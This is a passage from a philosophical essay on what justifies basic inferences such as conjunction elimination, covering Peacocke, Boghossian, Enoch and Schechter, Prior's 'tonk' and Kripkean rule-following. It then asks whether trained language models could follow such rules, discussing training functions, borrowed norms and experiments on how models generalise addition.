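In *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke*, Martin Montminy criticises both versions of the account. He doubts that either primitively compelling transitions or implicit conceptions are psychologically real. Peacocke can't easily reply that he isn't doing psychology. He says that thinkers accept steps *because of* their form, and that implicit conceptions guide what they do. These are causal claims, so they are false if nothing in people's minds or brains fits them. Rives quotes Fodor's suggestion that one may have to choose between a theory of concepts that helps the theory of knowledge and one that helps to explain how the mind works, but Peacocke's causal claims make it hard for him to choose only the first.

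The suppression experiments provide some evidence about compelling transitions, since nearly everyone in them accepts the simplest form of modus ponens. But they don't show that people find it compelling in Peacocke's sense rather than just inferring the conclusion at once. Implicit conceptions are harder to test. If a person applies a concept correctly, the explanation could be tacit knowledge of its rule of reference, but it could equally be a set of habits that produces the same judgements. To separate the two, psychologists would need evidence such as a pattern of errors that only one explanation predicts.

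Montminy also objects that Peacocke relies on a dubious distinction between transitions that constitute a concept and transitions that depend on factual beliefs, and he extends the objection to implicit conceptions. Peter's case shows how hard the distinction can be to apply. His belief that there are no foxes is plainly factual, but his belief that "every F is a G" implies that there is an F could be either part of what he understands by "every" or a mistaken theory about it. Either way, he would reject the same sentence. Appealing to tacit knowledge instead of transitions doesn't remove the difficulty, because Peacocke still has to say which pieces of tacit knowledge belong to the concept.

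Witmer thinks a rule of reference might at least make the choice of constitutive steps less arbitrary, because one rule would unify and explain them. But the obvious rule for conjunction is the truth table, which makes the step from "p and q" to "q and p" as correct as the step to p. It gives Peacocke no reason to say that a thinker must find only the step to p compelling.

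## Why a compelling transition should count as justified

Even if Peacocke is right that everyone who has the concept of conjunction finds certain steps compelling, it doesn't follow that anyone is right to take those steps, because people find fallacies compelling too. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about Linda, who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most of them judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

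People make this mistake systematically, and Trafford (2013), in *Inference and Rational Commitment*, takes it as evidence that they can have the concept of conjunction without reasoning by its rules. But the mistake is about probability, and someone who makes it would presumably still conclude from "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" that she is a bank teller. Trafford also reports that many participants admitted the mistake and deferred to the rule. They seem to have treated their judgement as answerable to something else, so it wasn't *primitively* compelling. A bigot, however, may refuse to check his prejudices against anything. Peacocke needs to explain why the step from "p and q" to "p" is any better.

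### Justified without a reason to give

In *Blind Reasoning* (2003), a symposium by Boghossian and Williamson, Boghossian asks what a thinker needs, besides justified premises, for a deduction to justify its conclusion. In his example, he learns from a concert schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall today. He sees from a calendar that it is the 20th, and concludes that she is playing today. He is justified in believing both premises, and that justification doesn't rely on the conclusion.

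An inference's validity is not enough to justify a thinker in making it. Suppose someone learns that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and immediately concludes that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. This inference never leads from truth to falsehood, as Andrew Wiles showed by proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But someone who knows nothing of the proof isn't justified in making it, however obvious it seems to her. Boghossian argues that limiting the claim to *simple* inferences doesn't show that validity is enough, because a simple inference is presumably one whose validity is easy to grasp, and then grasping it justifies the thinker.

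But the thinker should not have to know by reflection that his premises support his conclusion. Suppose he knows that every instance of modus ponens is valid. To apply this to his inference about the concert, he has to reason that the inference is an instance of modus ponens and is therefore valid, and this reasoning uses modus ponens again. As in Carroll's regress, he would already need the justification he is trying to obtain.

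Laurence BonJour holds that people simply see, by rational insight, that a conclusion must be true if its premises are. Boghossian objects that nobody has explained what this seeing could be, since the conditional is an abstract object and can't affect anyone's mind. Wright suggested, without endorsing the idea, that appreciating that a conclusion follows might justify it directly, as seeing the sky justifies believing that it is blue. Boghossian thinks "if the premises are true, the conclusion must be" is too far from "I am justified in believing the conclusion" for the justification to be direct. He thinks the case is more like seeing dark clouds and believing that it will rain, where people rely on an unstated inference.

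He concludes that some inferences must be "blind but justifying". A thinker who makes such an inference has an entitlement, a justification that she need not be able to state. According to *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* (2023), validity is enough for some inferences to pass justification from premises to conclusion, while for others the thinker also needs justified beliefs about the step itself, and an account of entitlement still has to explain this difference.

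Boghossian's explanation appeals to what having a concept requires. Suppose nobody can have thoughts containing "if" without reasoning by modus ponens. Then nobody could have established that modus ponens is valid before starting to use it, and it seems unfair to blame a thinker for not having done so. Boghossian infers that she may use it blamelessly without a further reason. A similar argument would cover "and".

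### Tonk

Arthur Prior's connective "tonk" shows that this argument can't work for every set of rules. It has an introduction rule like that for "or" and an elimination rule like that for "and":

from p, to p tonk q  
from p tonk q, to q

A person who used both rules could infer from "it is cold" that the moon is made of cheese. Suppose p is true and q is false. The introduction rule goes from a true premise to "p tonk q", so it preserves truth only if "p tonk q" is true. The elimination rule goes from "p tonk q" to a false conclusion, so it preserves truth only if "p tonk q" is false. No truth function can make "p tonk q" both true and false, so none makes both rules preserve truth.

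On Peacocke's determination theory, therefore, "tonk" has no semantic value. As Trafford reports, Peacocke says there is no determinate way the world would have to be for "p tonk q" to be true. He concludes that the word expresses no concept, and so nobody can think a tonk thought or become entitled to the rules by having one. Boghossian also holds that there is no such concept, but because anyone who followed the rules would have to be prepared to infer anything from everything, and we could no longer recognise this as inferring.

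Nuel Belnap suggested a different test, on which adding a connective must not let people derive any new conclusion that doesn't contain it. "Tonk" fails this test too. But Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, point out that the result depends on which rules people already have. The rules for classical negation fail the test when added to the rules for "if" and "or", but nobody thinks this makes "not" meaningless.

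### Boche, aqua and flurg

Not every bad rule is incoherent. Michael Dummett discussed "boche", an old slur for Germans, which he took to have rules like these:

from "x is German", to "x is boche"  
from "x is boche", to "x is cruel"

These rules are consistent, and both would preserve truth if all Germans were cruel. But some Germans are kind. If a kind German is boche, the second rule leads to a falsehood, and if not, the first does. Peacocke's test would therefore exclude "boche" along with "tonk". Boghossian finds it hard to believe that racists who use such a word fail to express complete thoughts. Schechter and Enoch add that words such as "chaste" and "blasphemous" may also involve false evaluations, yet people have surely believed that someone was chaste.

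Williamson doesn't think "boche" has these rules. In his half of the *Blind Reasoning* symposium, he rejects this account of slurs along with other links between understanding and inference. According to Schechter and Enoch, he thinks "boche" means the same as "German" and that its offensiveness comes from how it is used. That seems a reasonable view of slurs, but Boghossian has other examples, whose rules do preserve truth.

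Someone might think that water consists of some other stuff, which he calls "aqua", and that aqua in turn consists of H₂O. He adopts two rules, from "x is water" to "x is aqua" and from "x is aqua" to "x is H₂O". Because water is H₂O, these rules may never lead him into error. But that water is H₂O was a discovery in chemistry, and he can't become entitled to believe it just by introducing a word.

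"Flurg" does the same for mathematics. Its rules lead from "x is an elliptical equation" to "x is flurg", and then to "x can be correlated with a modular form". Together they amount to the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture. Wiles proved an important case of it while proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and other mathematicians proved the rest in 1999. Schechter and Enoch say that science and mathematics would have been much easier if people could justify such steps just by adopting a concept.

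Schechter and Enoch ask us to imagine thinkers who are disposed to take the flurg steps without relying on anything more fundamental. These thinkers would not be justified, so it would not help Peacocke to reply that no one actually finds the steps primitively compelling. If he says that the thinkers *ought* to treat the steps as answerable to a proof, he is using a norm of justification to explain justification. Ludwig's dilemma about the third clause also applies here, because a purely psychological reading of the clause doesn't supply an entitlement.

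### Defective concepts

Boghossian accepts that "aqua" and "flurg" express concepts, but calls the concepts defective. No one can have them without accepting a claim that ought to be open to question. He contrasts them with the concept of a neutrino. We can divide the theory of neutrinos into two claims:

There is something that behaves as the theory describes.  
If there is something that behaves as the theory describes, neutrinos behave that way.

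To have the concept, a physicist needs to accept only the conditional claim. She can then doubt that neutrinos exist and argue about it with a colleague. A concept that also required her to accept the existence claim would be defective, even if the theory were true. Boghossian's general rule is that people ought to use a conditional version of a concept whenever one is available.

Some concepts have no conditional version. To have a conditional version of "if", a thinker would have to suppose that *if* some truth function makes modus ponens valid, she may use it, and this supposition already contains "if". Since she can't have the conditional version, Boghossian argues, she isn't irresponsible in using the ordinary concept. His restricted principle is that the rules in the possession condition for a *non-defective* concept are entitling. It covers modus ponens and excludes aqua, flurg and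 boche.

The principle's implications for "and" are less clear. The conditional version of "flurg" itself uses conjunction, which suggests that a thinker needs "and" to be cautious about anything else. But she can express the same thing with "not" and "if", understood as truth functions, since "p and q" is true just when it is not the case that if p, then not q. A thinker with those two words and a way of talking about truth functions could apparently have introduced "and" conditionally. Boghossian's rule would then make her ordinary "and" defective, but not the "and" of someone who lacked those other words. It is odd that her right to conclude that it is wet should depend on whether she has them. Boghossian says that he has no systematic theory of which concepts are indispensable in the required way.

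### What the restriction costs

Schechter and Enoch think the restriction leaves concepts with a minor role. To reach his conclusion, Boghossian has to assume that it is blameworthy to foreclose an open question, that nobody is to blame for failing to do the impossible, and that blameless reasoning is justified. None of these principles is about concepts, which only help determine how the principles apply to modus ponens.

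They also object that a concept-based account covers too few cases. People are justified in relying on memory and in inferring the best explanation of what they observe, and these seem as basic as modus ponens. But young children and animals can rely on memory without having the concept of the past, and someone could have the concept of an explanation without being disposed to believe the best one. It would be odd if modus ponens and memory had entirely different kinds of justification. This objection isn't decisive, since a deduction guarantees its conclusion and memory doesn't, but it counts in favour of an account that covers both.

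The gap between being blameless and being justified seems more serious. Someone brought up in isolation on false beliefs may be blameless in holding them without being justified. A person who cares whether q is true, and believes both p and "if p then q", sometimes *ought* to conclude q, but being blameless in concluding it means only that she may.

Demont (2008) argues in *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity* that being justified in inferring by a logical law is worthless unless one can also be justified in claiming that the inference is valid. That is too strong, because a child who can't make any such claim still gains knowledge from her inferences. She may later be able to justify the claim with an argument that itself uses modus ponens. Boghossian defends circular arguments of this kind. But someone who reasoned with "tonk" could use tonk to prove that tonk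 is valid, so a circular argument can help only a thinker who was already entitled to the rule.

### Compelling rules for "true"

Trafford objects that the concept-based view can't separate true normative commitments from false ones. If "tonk" shows that having certain rules doesn't by itself justify anyone in using them, he argues, then the justification must come from the rules' preserving truth, and having the concept plays no part in it. He adds a more familiar example, the word "true". It seems to have two rules, among the most compelling there are, that take us from "snow is white" to "'snow is white' is true" and back again, and likewise for every other sentence.

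The sentence "This sentence is not true" is known as the Liar. If it is true, then things are as it says, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are as it says, so it is true. Given classical logic, the two rules for "true" lead to a contradiction, and no semantic value makes them preserve truth in every case. By Peacocke's test, "true" would then express no concept, though people constantly use it to say things that are true or false.

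Peacocke could restrict the rules so that they don't apply to sentences like the Liar, as logicians have done in several ways. But finding a good restriction took difficult theoretical work, and someone who has never come across the paradox finds the unrestricted rules just as compelling as the restricted ones. So her sense that the steps are right can't distinguish the two sets of rules. As with McGee's election, we need to know which steps are correct before we can say which belong in the possession condition.

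Peacocke can still use the possession conditions for "and" to explain why the steps preserve truth. But Trafford is right that this explains the steps' reliability, and that showing the thinker is justified requires a further argument. Peacocke's argument, as Schechter and Enoch quote it, is that a guarantee of truth "is as good as justification can get". But the thinker who guesses at Fermat's theorem has the same guarantee and isn't justified.

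### Whether inferring already needs an inference

Boghossian later came to doubt the foundations of his account. In *Blind Reasoning*, he assumes that a person who deduces a conclusion takes her premises to justify it, and mentions in a footnote that it is tricky to say what this taking is. Boghossian (2012) returns to the question in *What is inference?* and writes that a correct understanding of inference threatens to undermine his concept-based account.

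If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, Carroll's regress starts again. If it is following a rule, we face the regress that Boghossian finds in rule-following. An account on which a thinker has the concept "if" because she infers by modus ponens can't then treat inferring as more basic than having that concept. To take her premises to support q, she may already need the thought that *if* they are true, q is.

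Boghossian has since suggested that rule-following is a basic mental capacity that we can't analyse. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he defends an agential conception of inference, on which it is something a person does rather than something that happens in her. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, avoid the regress more simply. They hold that the core of inference is a transition between mental representations guided by a rule built into the mind's architecture, and that making such a transition is enough for an implicit kind of taking.

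This seems a plausible way to stop the regress, and it fits the causal reading of Peacocke's claim that thinkers accept steps because of their form. But a mind could have a bad rule built into it, such as affirming the consequent, which infers p from "if p then q" and q. So architecture explains how someone can take a step without a reason, but not whether she is right to take it.

### Methods that required projects need

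Two of Boghossian's critics look for the justification in what people need their reasoning for. Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, start from a story by Hans Reichenbach. A blind man lost in the mountains feels a path with his stick. He has no evidence that it leads to safety, but he can only get out by following it, so it is reasonable for him to go on. They think something similar is true of basic methods of forming beliefs. A thinker is justified in using such a method if she rationally ought to engage in some project and two conditions hold:

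1. She can succeed in the project by using the method.
2. She can't succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

One such project is planning for the future. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if it rains has to think a conditional thought, and when she sees rain she has to draw the conclusion. If modus ponens didn't work, her planning would fail. Affirming the consequent has no comparable role. She doesn't need to know any of this to be justified, and her justification is only *prima facie*, so other considerations can defeat it.

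This account brings purposes back in, but unlike Millikan's, they don't depend on what an agent's ancestors did. Enoch and Schechter's projects are ones that a rational agent ought to have. They think rational requirement may be impossible to explain in more basic normative terms. In *On Epistemic Entitlement II*, Wright (2014) defines a cognitive project much more broadly, as any question together with a procedure one could competently carry out to answer it, so even an astrologer has cognitive projects. By limiting their account to required projects, Enoch and Schechter avoid justifying whatever methods astrologers need.

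One might object that Enoch and Schechter's argument gives people only a practical reason to use a method, like a bribe to believe something, and no reason to think its results are true. Suppose someone threatens to distort your perception unless you use a foolish method. Using it would then help you understand the world. Enoch and Schechter answer that you wouldn't be succeeding *by* that method, and that their account covers only methods you use without having reasoned your way to them. They also point out that nobody succeeds in explaining the world if all her beliefs are badly wrong. This gives the account some connection with truth, though a looser one than a truth table does.

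The account is too loose to single out one rule. Many rules of explanation differ slightly from the ones people use, but would work about as well in any situation people are likely to face. Enoch and Schechter accept that these rules would be justified too. It seems that a rule that differs from the one for "and" only in sentences of over a million words would also be justified. Enoch and Schechter leave it to others to say what makes a person follow one rule rather than another, since they think every theory of justification faces that problem.

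### Justified steps and reliable steps

Wedgwood (2011), in *Primitively rational belief-forming processes*, discusses an approach that ties reasons for belief to reasoning. He focuses on ways of forming beliefs, such as trusting one's senses, that are rational although they can produce false beliefs, and whose rationality doesn't come from independent support for their reliability. This separates justification from reliability, which seems right for someone whom a demon deceives with false experiences. She reasons as well as anyone else, though most of her conclusions are false. We still need to know why some basic steps are rational and others aren't. Boghossian considers simply listing the good ones, but objects that they must have something in common that makes them good.

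Someone who thinks reliability justifies a step can appeal to natural selection. Creatures with mostly true beliefs about food and predators left more descendants, so their reliability is no accident. This explains much about perception and memory but less about inference, since selection may also favour quick methods that are often wrong, such as fearing every stranger. Reliability also doesn't seem sufficient for justification. BonJour imagines Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence for or against his power, who finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Norman seems irresponsible, and it isn't obvious that he would be less so if his power had evolved. Enoch and Schechter suggest that if he needed clairvoyance to find his way around, it might be like perception, but then his need would be what justifies him.

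For "and", a combination of views explains the most. Peacocke can explain why the step from "p and q" to "p" is reliable, and Enoch and Schechter can explain why a thinker may take it without a reason, since she could hardly plan or inquire if she couldn't use the parts of what she believes. Boghossian's account could replace theirs if "and" turned out to have no conditional version, but it would show only that she is permitted to take the step. Enoch and Schechter's view comes closest to explaining both justification and reliability by itself, and it also covers memory and perception. But it requires only that a thinker who is justified in using a method be able to succeed with it in situations close enough to her own, which is much weaker than the guarantee that "p" is true whenever "p and q" is.

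## Which grounds of normativity a trained model could have

A large language model, a neural network trained on text, can also output "it is wet" after "it is cold and wet". The accounts discussed so far were made for people and other animals, and they imply different answers about whether anything makes this step correct for a model.

A neural network turns its input into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Training adjusts some of these numbers, called weights. A language model receives text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The weights start out random. A training algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next, measures the error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. The error is usually the negative logarithm of that token's predicted probability, so a probability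 of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. After this pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model. In one common method, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second network to predict these rankings, then use an algorithm to adjust the model so that its answers score well with the second network.

### Functions from training

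Natural selection preserved the hoverfly's mechanism because of what it did, and training might preserve a network's internal states for the same kind of reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use this idea to argue that some language models have states that represent things in the world. They require that such a state carry information about something, as smoke does about fire, and that evolution, learning or training have preserved it because it carries that information.

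Few people have encountered enriched uranium, but their word refers to it through a chain of testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model trained only on text adds one more link to such chains. If so, the model need not fail the first condition just because it has never encountered uranium.

The second condition is harder to meet, because whether a model has predicted the next token correctly depends on the text, not on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call prediction the model's proximate function and look for further functions that involve the world, finding the clearest one in fine-tuning. When people rank answers partly by whether they are true, training preserves states that help to produce true answers. Those states then fail to perform their function whenever the model gives a false answer, however often that happens.

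The choice between these functions affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose the input is the homework of a pupil who never carries when adding, and it ends with "19 + 19 =". The model should output 28 if its function is to predict text, but 38 if its function is to state truths. The same is true of inference, since people write many fallacies and a good predictor of their writing has to reproduce them.

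Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that training gives a model no function that involves the world. Learning to predict text doesn't require any connection with the world, because a model could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language in which no word referred to anything. Grindrod also thinks it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning determined whether a model's words meant anything. GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on many tasks without any fine-tuning.

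But a function depends on why a state persists, not on how much the state contributes to a system's performance. A small change late in an animal's evolution can give an organ a new function. The premise is also weaker now, because fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later summary of their paper for the Brains Blog. They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone is sometimes enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the positions of the pieces because this helps it predict the next move.

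A more serious problem for the argument from fine-tuning is that people rank answers by what they believe. If most of them believe a falsehood, training favours it. When they are right, a state that tracks the facts and a state that tracks people's beliefs do equally well in training. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that people's approval is like the image on a hoverfly's retina, which matters only as a means of catching a female. But a male fly left no descendants unless there really was a female, whereas training changes a model's weights the same way whether or not the approved answer is true. Their argument is stronger when developers check answers independently of anyone's opinion, for example by rewarding a model only if a calculator confirms its sum.

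Training on sensory recordings wouldn't solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people had seen, heard and done. It would learn to predict more recordings, but would still need a function that involved the world. Robots are better candidates if their training depends on whether their actions succeed. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that a representation's connection to the world is what matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

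One might also worry that too many things have functions. Commenting on the summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. Millikan can accept that the controller has functions and can malfunction, since the same is true of hearts. But then having functions isn't enough to make something a reasoner, so an account of inference needs states with the more specific function of leading from true premises to true conclusions.

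### Deviant rules that fit the training data

Training history doesn't by itself exclude deviant rules. Suppose that no training example contains a number with more than a thousand digits. A network that computed addition would then have the same error as one that gave the sum when both numbers had at most a thousand digits and 5 otherwise, because the algorithm measures error only on the training examples. Some feature of the algorithm may make it more likely to produce the network that computes addition, but this would explain what models tend to do, not which of their outputs are correct.

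A teleological theorist can repeat Millikan's argument about the quoverfly. The clause about longer numbers plays no part in explaining why the error fell, so a model that outputs 5 for longer numbers is malfunctioning, even if it always does so. This argument again assumes that some generalisations are more natural than others. The assumption is riskier for models than for people. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's states might represent features of the world that match no human concept, and if they do, the generalisation that best explains the model's success in training might not be one that people find natural.

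The theorist can also appeal to the history of the training algorithm. Developers usually test a network on examples withheld from training, and they keep using algorithms whose networks do well. The algorithm therefore has the function of finding patterns that extend beyond the training examples, much like the inherited mechanisms for forming concepts that Millikan left to psychologists. This gives the theorist a reason to count mere memorisation as a failure. But the algorithm's function doesn't separate addition from the thousand-digit rule, because the withheld examples are also finite. Saying that the developers intended the network to add doesn't help either, since Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes it true that they meant addition.

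For "and", it may not matter whether training gave the model a function that involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that logical connectives might get their meaning entirely from their relations to other expressions. They don't think this is enough for most words. The similarities among a model's representations of colour words may match the similarities among colours, but it is trivially easy to find some mapping between two sets of things. If relations to other expressions are enough for "and", a model could learn its meaning from text alone. But those relations would also have to exclude "quand", and the training data is unlikely to contain any sentence long enough to distinguish the two.

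### Peacocke's three clauses

For Peacocke, what matters is whether the model now finds the step from "p and q" to "p" primitively compelling, however it was trained.

His first clause requires the model to find the step compelling. Giving the conclusion a high probability isn't enough, because that probability is about which token comes next in a text. People seldom write "it is cold and wet, so it is wet" because it is too obvious, so a good predictor might give that conclusion a low probability. It gives "time" a very high probability after "once upon a", which involves no inference. If the model is told to imitate a bad reasoner, a fallacy can be the most probable continuation.

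Someone who finds the step compelling is drawn to accept the conclusion when she accepts the premise, so a model would need something like acceptance. Paul Horwich holds that a word's meaning depends on which sentences containing it speakers regularly accept in which circumstances. Janović and Babič (2026) apply his theory to chatbots in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* and explain that he thinks one can describe acceptance without mentioning meaning or truth. Roughly, a person accepts a sentence if she reasons and behaves as if she holds it true. By this standard, a model given "it is cold and wet" might accept "it is wet" if it recommends an umbrella, answers no when asked whether the pavement is dry, and plans a route that avoids mud.

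But a model can also do these things while continuing a story in which it is wet, so accepting the sentence would have to differ from playing along with it. To find the step compelling, the model would also have to be drawn to the conclusion when it had some reason to resist, as Vanna still feels the pull of a rule that she rejects.

The second clause rules out a thinker who finds the step compelling because she has inferred it from other premises or principles. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a model that could take the step only this way would fail the clause. A model that takes the step at once still carries out many calculations, but so does a human brain, and Peacocke doesn't count everything that happens in a brain as an inference. Such a model would fail the clause only if it relied on an internal state with the content of a further premise,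 such as that both parts of a true conjunction are true.

The third clause says that a thinker need not treat the step as answerable to anything else. On its weaker reading, the clause describes the concept and sets no condition for the model to meet. It still distinguishes the step from judgements that need checking, such as the mechanic's judgement that the bearing has worn out. We would have some evidence that a model respects this difference if it withdrew "the bearing has worn out" after receiving a photograph of an intact bearing, but moved from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet" without looking for evidence.

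The second and third clauses are easy to satisfy because they are negative. Even a thermostat satisfies them, since it doesn't infer its steps from other premises or treat them as answerable to anything. Whether a model's transitions are primitively compelling therefore depends almost entirely on what "compelling" means, which, as Ludwig complained, Peacocke doesn't explain. Until someone explains it, nobody can establish whether a model satisfies the first clause.

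The requirement that the model take the step *because of its form* is easier to investigate, since researchers can inspect and alter a model's weights. On the causal reading, a model satisfies it if the same mechanism leads from "p and q" to "p" whatever p and q are about. A model might instead have learnt thousands of separate associations, with one mechanism leading from "cold and wet" to "cold" and another from "salt and pepper" to "salt". Researchers could tell these two cases apart by disabling part of the network and checking which inferences fail.

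Even full knowledge of the mechanism wouldn't answer Kripke's sceptic. A model has a maximum input length and draws no conclusion from a conjunction that exceeds it, so its behaviour fits "quand" as well as "and". Developers can sometimes raise the maximum, so asking what a model would do with a longer sentence is less fanciful than asking what a person would do with a brain the size of the universe. But they could raise it in several ways, perhaps with different results, and some conjunctions would still be too long.

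Whether a model would be *justified* in taking the step is a separate question. Enoch and Schechter tie justification to projects that a thinker is rationally required to pursue, such as planning for the future. A model that only continues text doesn't seem to have any such projects. A model that a user gives a multi-step task needs some way of drawing conclusions to complete it, but it doesn't follow that the model is rationally required to pursue the task.

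### The child and the parrot again

After 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 40, a model will very probably output 42. Ginsborg's criterion is whether it takes 42 to fit, as the child does and the parrot doesn't. If asked, the model will probably write that 42 belongs there and 43 doesn't. This is weaker evidence than the same words from a child, because the training text contains many remarks about which answers are right. Similarly, a trainer could teach the parrot to say "that's right" after "green". The evidence would be stronger if developers removed every remark about correctness from the training text and the model still objected to 43 in some way.

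Those who think a model might be like the child can point out that Ginsborg offers no test for telling the two apart. On her account, 42 seems to fit because the child is disposed to say it, so comparing the numbers that the child and the model produce can't show whether they differ. Ginsborg also doesn't analyse the attitude of taking 42 to fit. Anyone who attributes this attitude to the child because of her surprise and insistence needs to explain why similar behaviour is weaker evidence of it in a model.

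The explanation might come from learning. For Ginsborg, the child's sense of what fits helps her acquire concepts. But during a model's training, the algorithm compares the output with the right answer and changes the weights, whether or not anything in the model registers a misfit. Janović and Babič make the related point that the algorithm does for a model what the linguistic community does for a child.

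Janović and Babič also discuss self-correction, which Horwich considered as a possible mark of following a rule. They think chatbots have very little capacity for it, because chatbots can't evaluate their own outputs and they revise them only when a user tells them to. This is out of date for models that write out their reasoning, which often correct a step without being told to. But a correction shows a sense of what fits only if the model makes it because the step seems wrong, and not just because corrections are common in that kind of text. For now, the parrot still seems the better comparison, but Ginsborg's account makes this very hard to establish.

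### Norms borrowed from speakers

The standard of correctness for a model's words might come from speakers of English. A misprinted timetable has no thoughts, but it can be wrong about a train because the people who write and read timetables supply the standard.

Grindrod defends a view of this kind. He thinks we should ask what it takes to use a public language, rather than whether a model has meaningful mental states. Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who deal with the bearer and can add to the community's information about it, and consumers, who only draw on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are consumers of every name they use. He cites as evidence experiments in which models could often identify a name in a sentence as that of a person, a place or an organisation, without fine-tuning for the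 task. Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in the practice of using the name, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

Grindrod also uses Millikan's account of language. For Millikan, a word survives because both speakers and hearers benefit from its use, and its function is what it does for them. A new use of the word is meaningful if that function helps to explain why the word appears again. The function doesn't help to explain why an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace an English sentence. According to Grindrod, it does help to explain a language model's output, because the model has learned many of the factors that lead people to use a word. A program that predicts each word only from the one before it has learned very few. But this difference is one of degree, so it doesn't establish how much a system must learn before its words are meaningful.

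In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots*, Koch reaches a similar conclusion from Kripke's theory that a name refers to whatever its earlier uses lead back to. Kripke also required speakers to intend to refer to the same thing as the people they learnt the name from. Koch assumes that current models don't have mental states like ours, but argues that they can still inherit reference from their training text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise traces any reference in models to the patterns that people leave in language when they refer to things.

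If a model's "and" is the English word, then "it is cold and wet, so it isn't wet" is a mistake in its output, whatever happens inside the network. Kripke's sceptic then raises no separate problem about the model's use of "and", because the word has whatever meaning the community has given it. But if nothing about the community rules out that "and" means "quand", then nothing rules it out for the model either.

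It is less clear that a model *follows* the community's rules. Wilfrid Sellars described how fluent speakers use reinforcement to train learners to make transitions such as the one from "p" and "q" to "p and q". The learners conform to the rule before they can represent it. Janović and Babič distinguish knowing a rule and applying it, following a rule without knowing that one does, and merely behaving as if one followed it. They set aside the idea that a model knows the rules and applies them. Horwich thinks that someone follows a rule without knowing it if an idealised law governs her use of a word, allowing for occasional deviations. A trained model seems to meet this condition, because its use of most words closely matches the community's. But Janović and Babič wonder whether its behaviour is merely lawlike, like the Earth's orbit. They conclude that chatbots neither support Horwich's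 theory nor count against its rivals.

Borrowed norms apply to the sentences a model outputs, but not obviously to the calculations that produce them, which aren't in English. And if English speakers supply the whole standard, the model is subject to it only in the way the timetable is. A defender can answer that people borrow most of their meanings too, like Burge's patient, who says he has arthritis in his thigh. But the patient will accept a doctor's correction as a correction of what *he* said. To show that a model is more like him than like the timetable, one would have to show that it treats its words as open to correction by other speakers, which is again a question about the model's own states.

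### Two models with the same weights

A fault could, by an enormous coincidence, fill a computer's memory with random numbers identical to the weights of a trained language model. This duplicate would be a counterpart of Davidson's Swampman. Given the same inputs, it would give every token the same probability as the trained model, but it would have no training history.

| Account | Does it treat the two models differently? | Reason |
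|---|---|---|
| Functions from training | Yes | Only the trained model has states that training preserved because of what they did |
| Compelling transitions | Not for "and" | If one takes the step because of its form, so does the other |
| Primitive normativity | At first, for words | Both sense what fits or neither does, but the duplicate has no earlier uses for a response to fit |
| Borrowed norms | Yes | Only the trained model got its words from English speakers |

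Koch uses a similar case to support the view in the last row. He says that if a random letter generator happens to produce "Kripke was a philosopher", the result isn't an English sentence.

Some of these differences might not last long. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can genuinely learn from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights, and thereby acquire a function that lasts only while it processes that input. If so, the duplicate could acquire a function as soon as someone showed it a few sums. Its words might also become English once people relied on them. Grindrod notes Michaelson's argument that later events can help determine what an uttered word refers to.

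It seems right to treat the two models differently for names, because nothing connects the duplicate's first use of "Aristotle" with Aristotle. It seems wrong to do so for "and", because both models pass from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet" by the same mechanism, and their different pasts seem irrelevant to whether the conclusion follows. Someone who thinks that all the models' norms are borrowed can explain this intuition away by saying that we read both outputs as English, and that the step is correct in English. Peacocke can accept the intuition, but only if a model can find a step compelling.

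## What experiments show about the rules trained models follow

The network that adds correctly up to a thousand digits and then goes wrong was invented, but researchers have trained real networks much like it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained several small language models to add numbers up to a certain length and then tested them on longer numbers. One was Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, which they trained on numbers of up to 15 digits. It gave the exact answer to 94% of new sums in that range, to 0.1% of sums with 16 or 17 digits, and to none with 18 or 19.

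A simple dispositional account implies that this model's "+" stands for a function that departs from addition at about 16 digits, because the model's answers do so there. Millikan could say that the model malfunctions there, for the same reason as the invented network, and both accounts are consistent with every figure in the experiment.

Barman and colleagues also changed how another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, represents the positions of digits, so that it could line up units with units and tens with tens, but they added no information about carrying. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the original version got every longer sum wrong. The altered version got 73% right when the numbers had one or two extra digits, and 34% with three or four. So similar examples can lead to different continuations, depending on the network's design. Similarly, Ginsborg's parrot needs innate tendencies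 as well as training to go on to call a green apple "green". But the design explains only what the network does with longer numbers, and the researchers could count the change as an improvement because they already had addition in mind.

### Stating a rule and applying it

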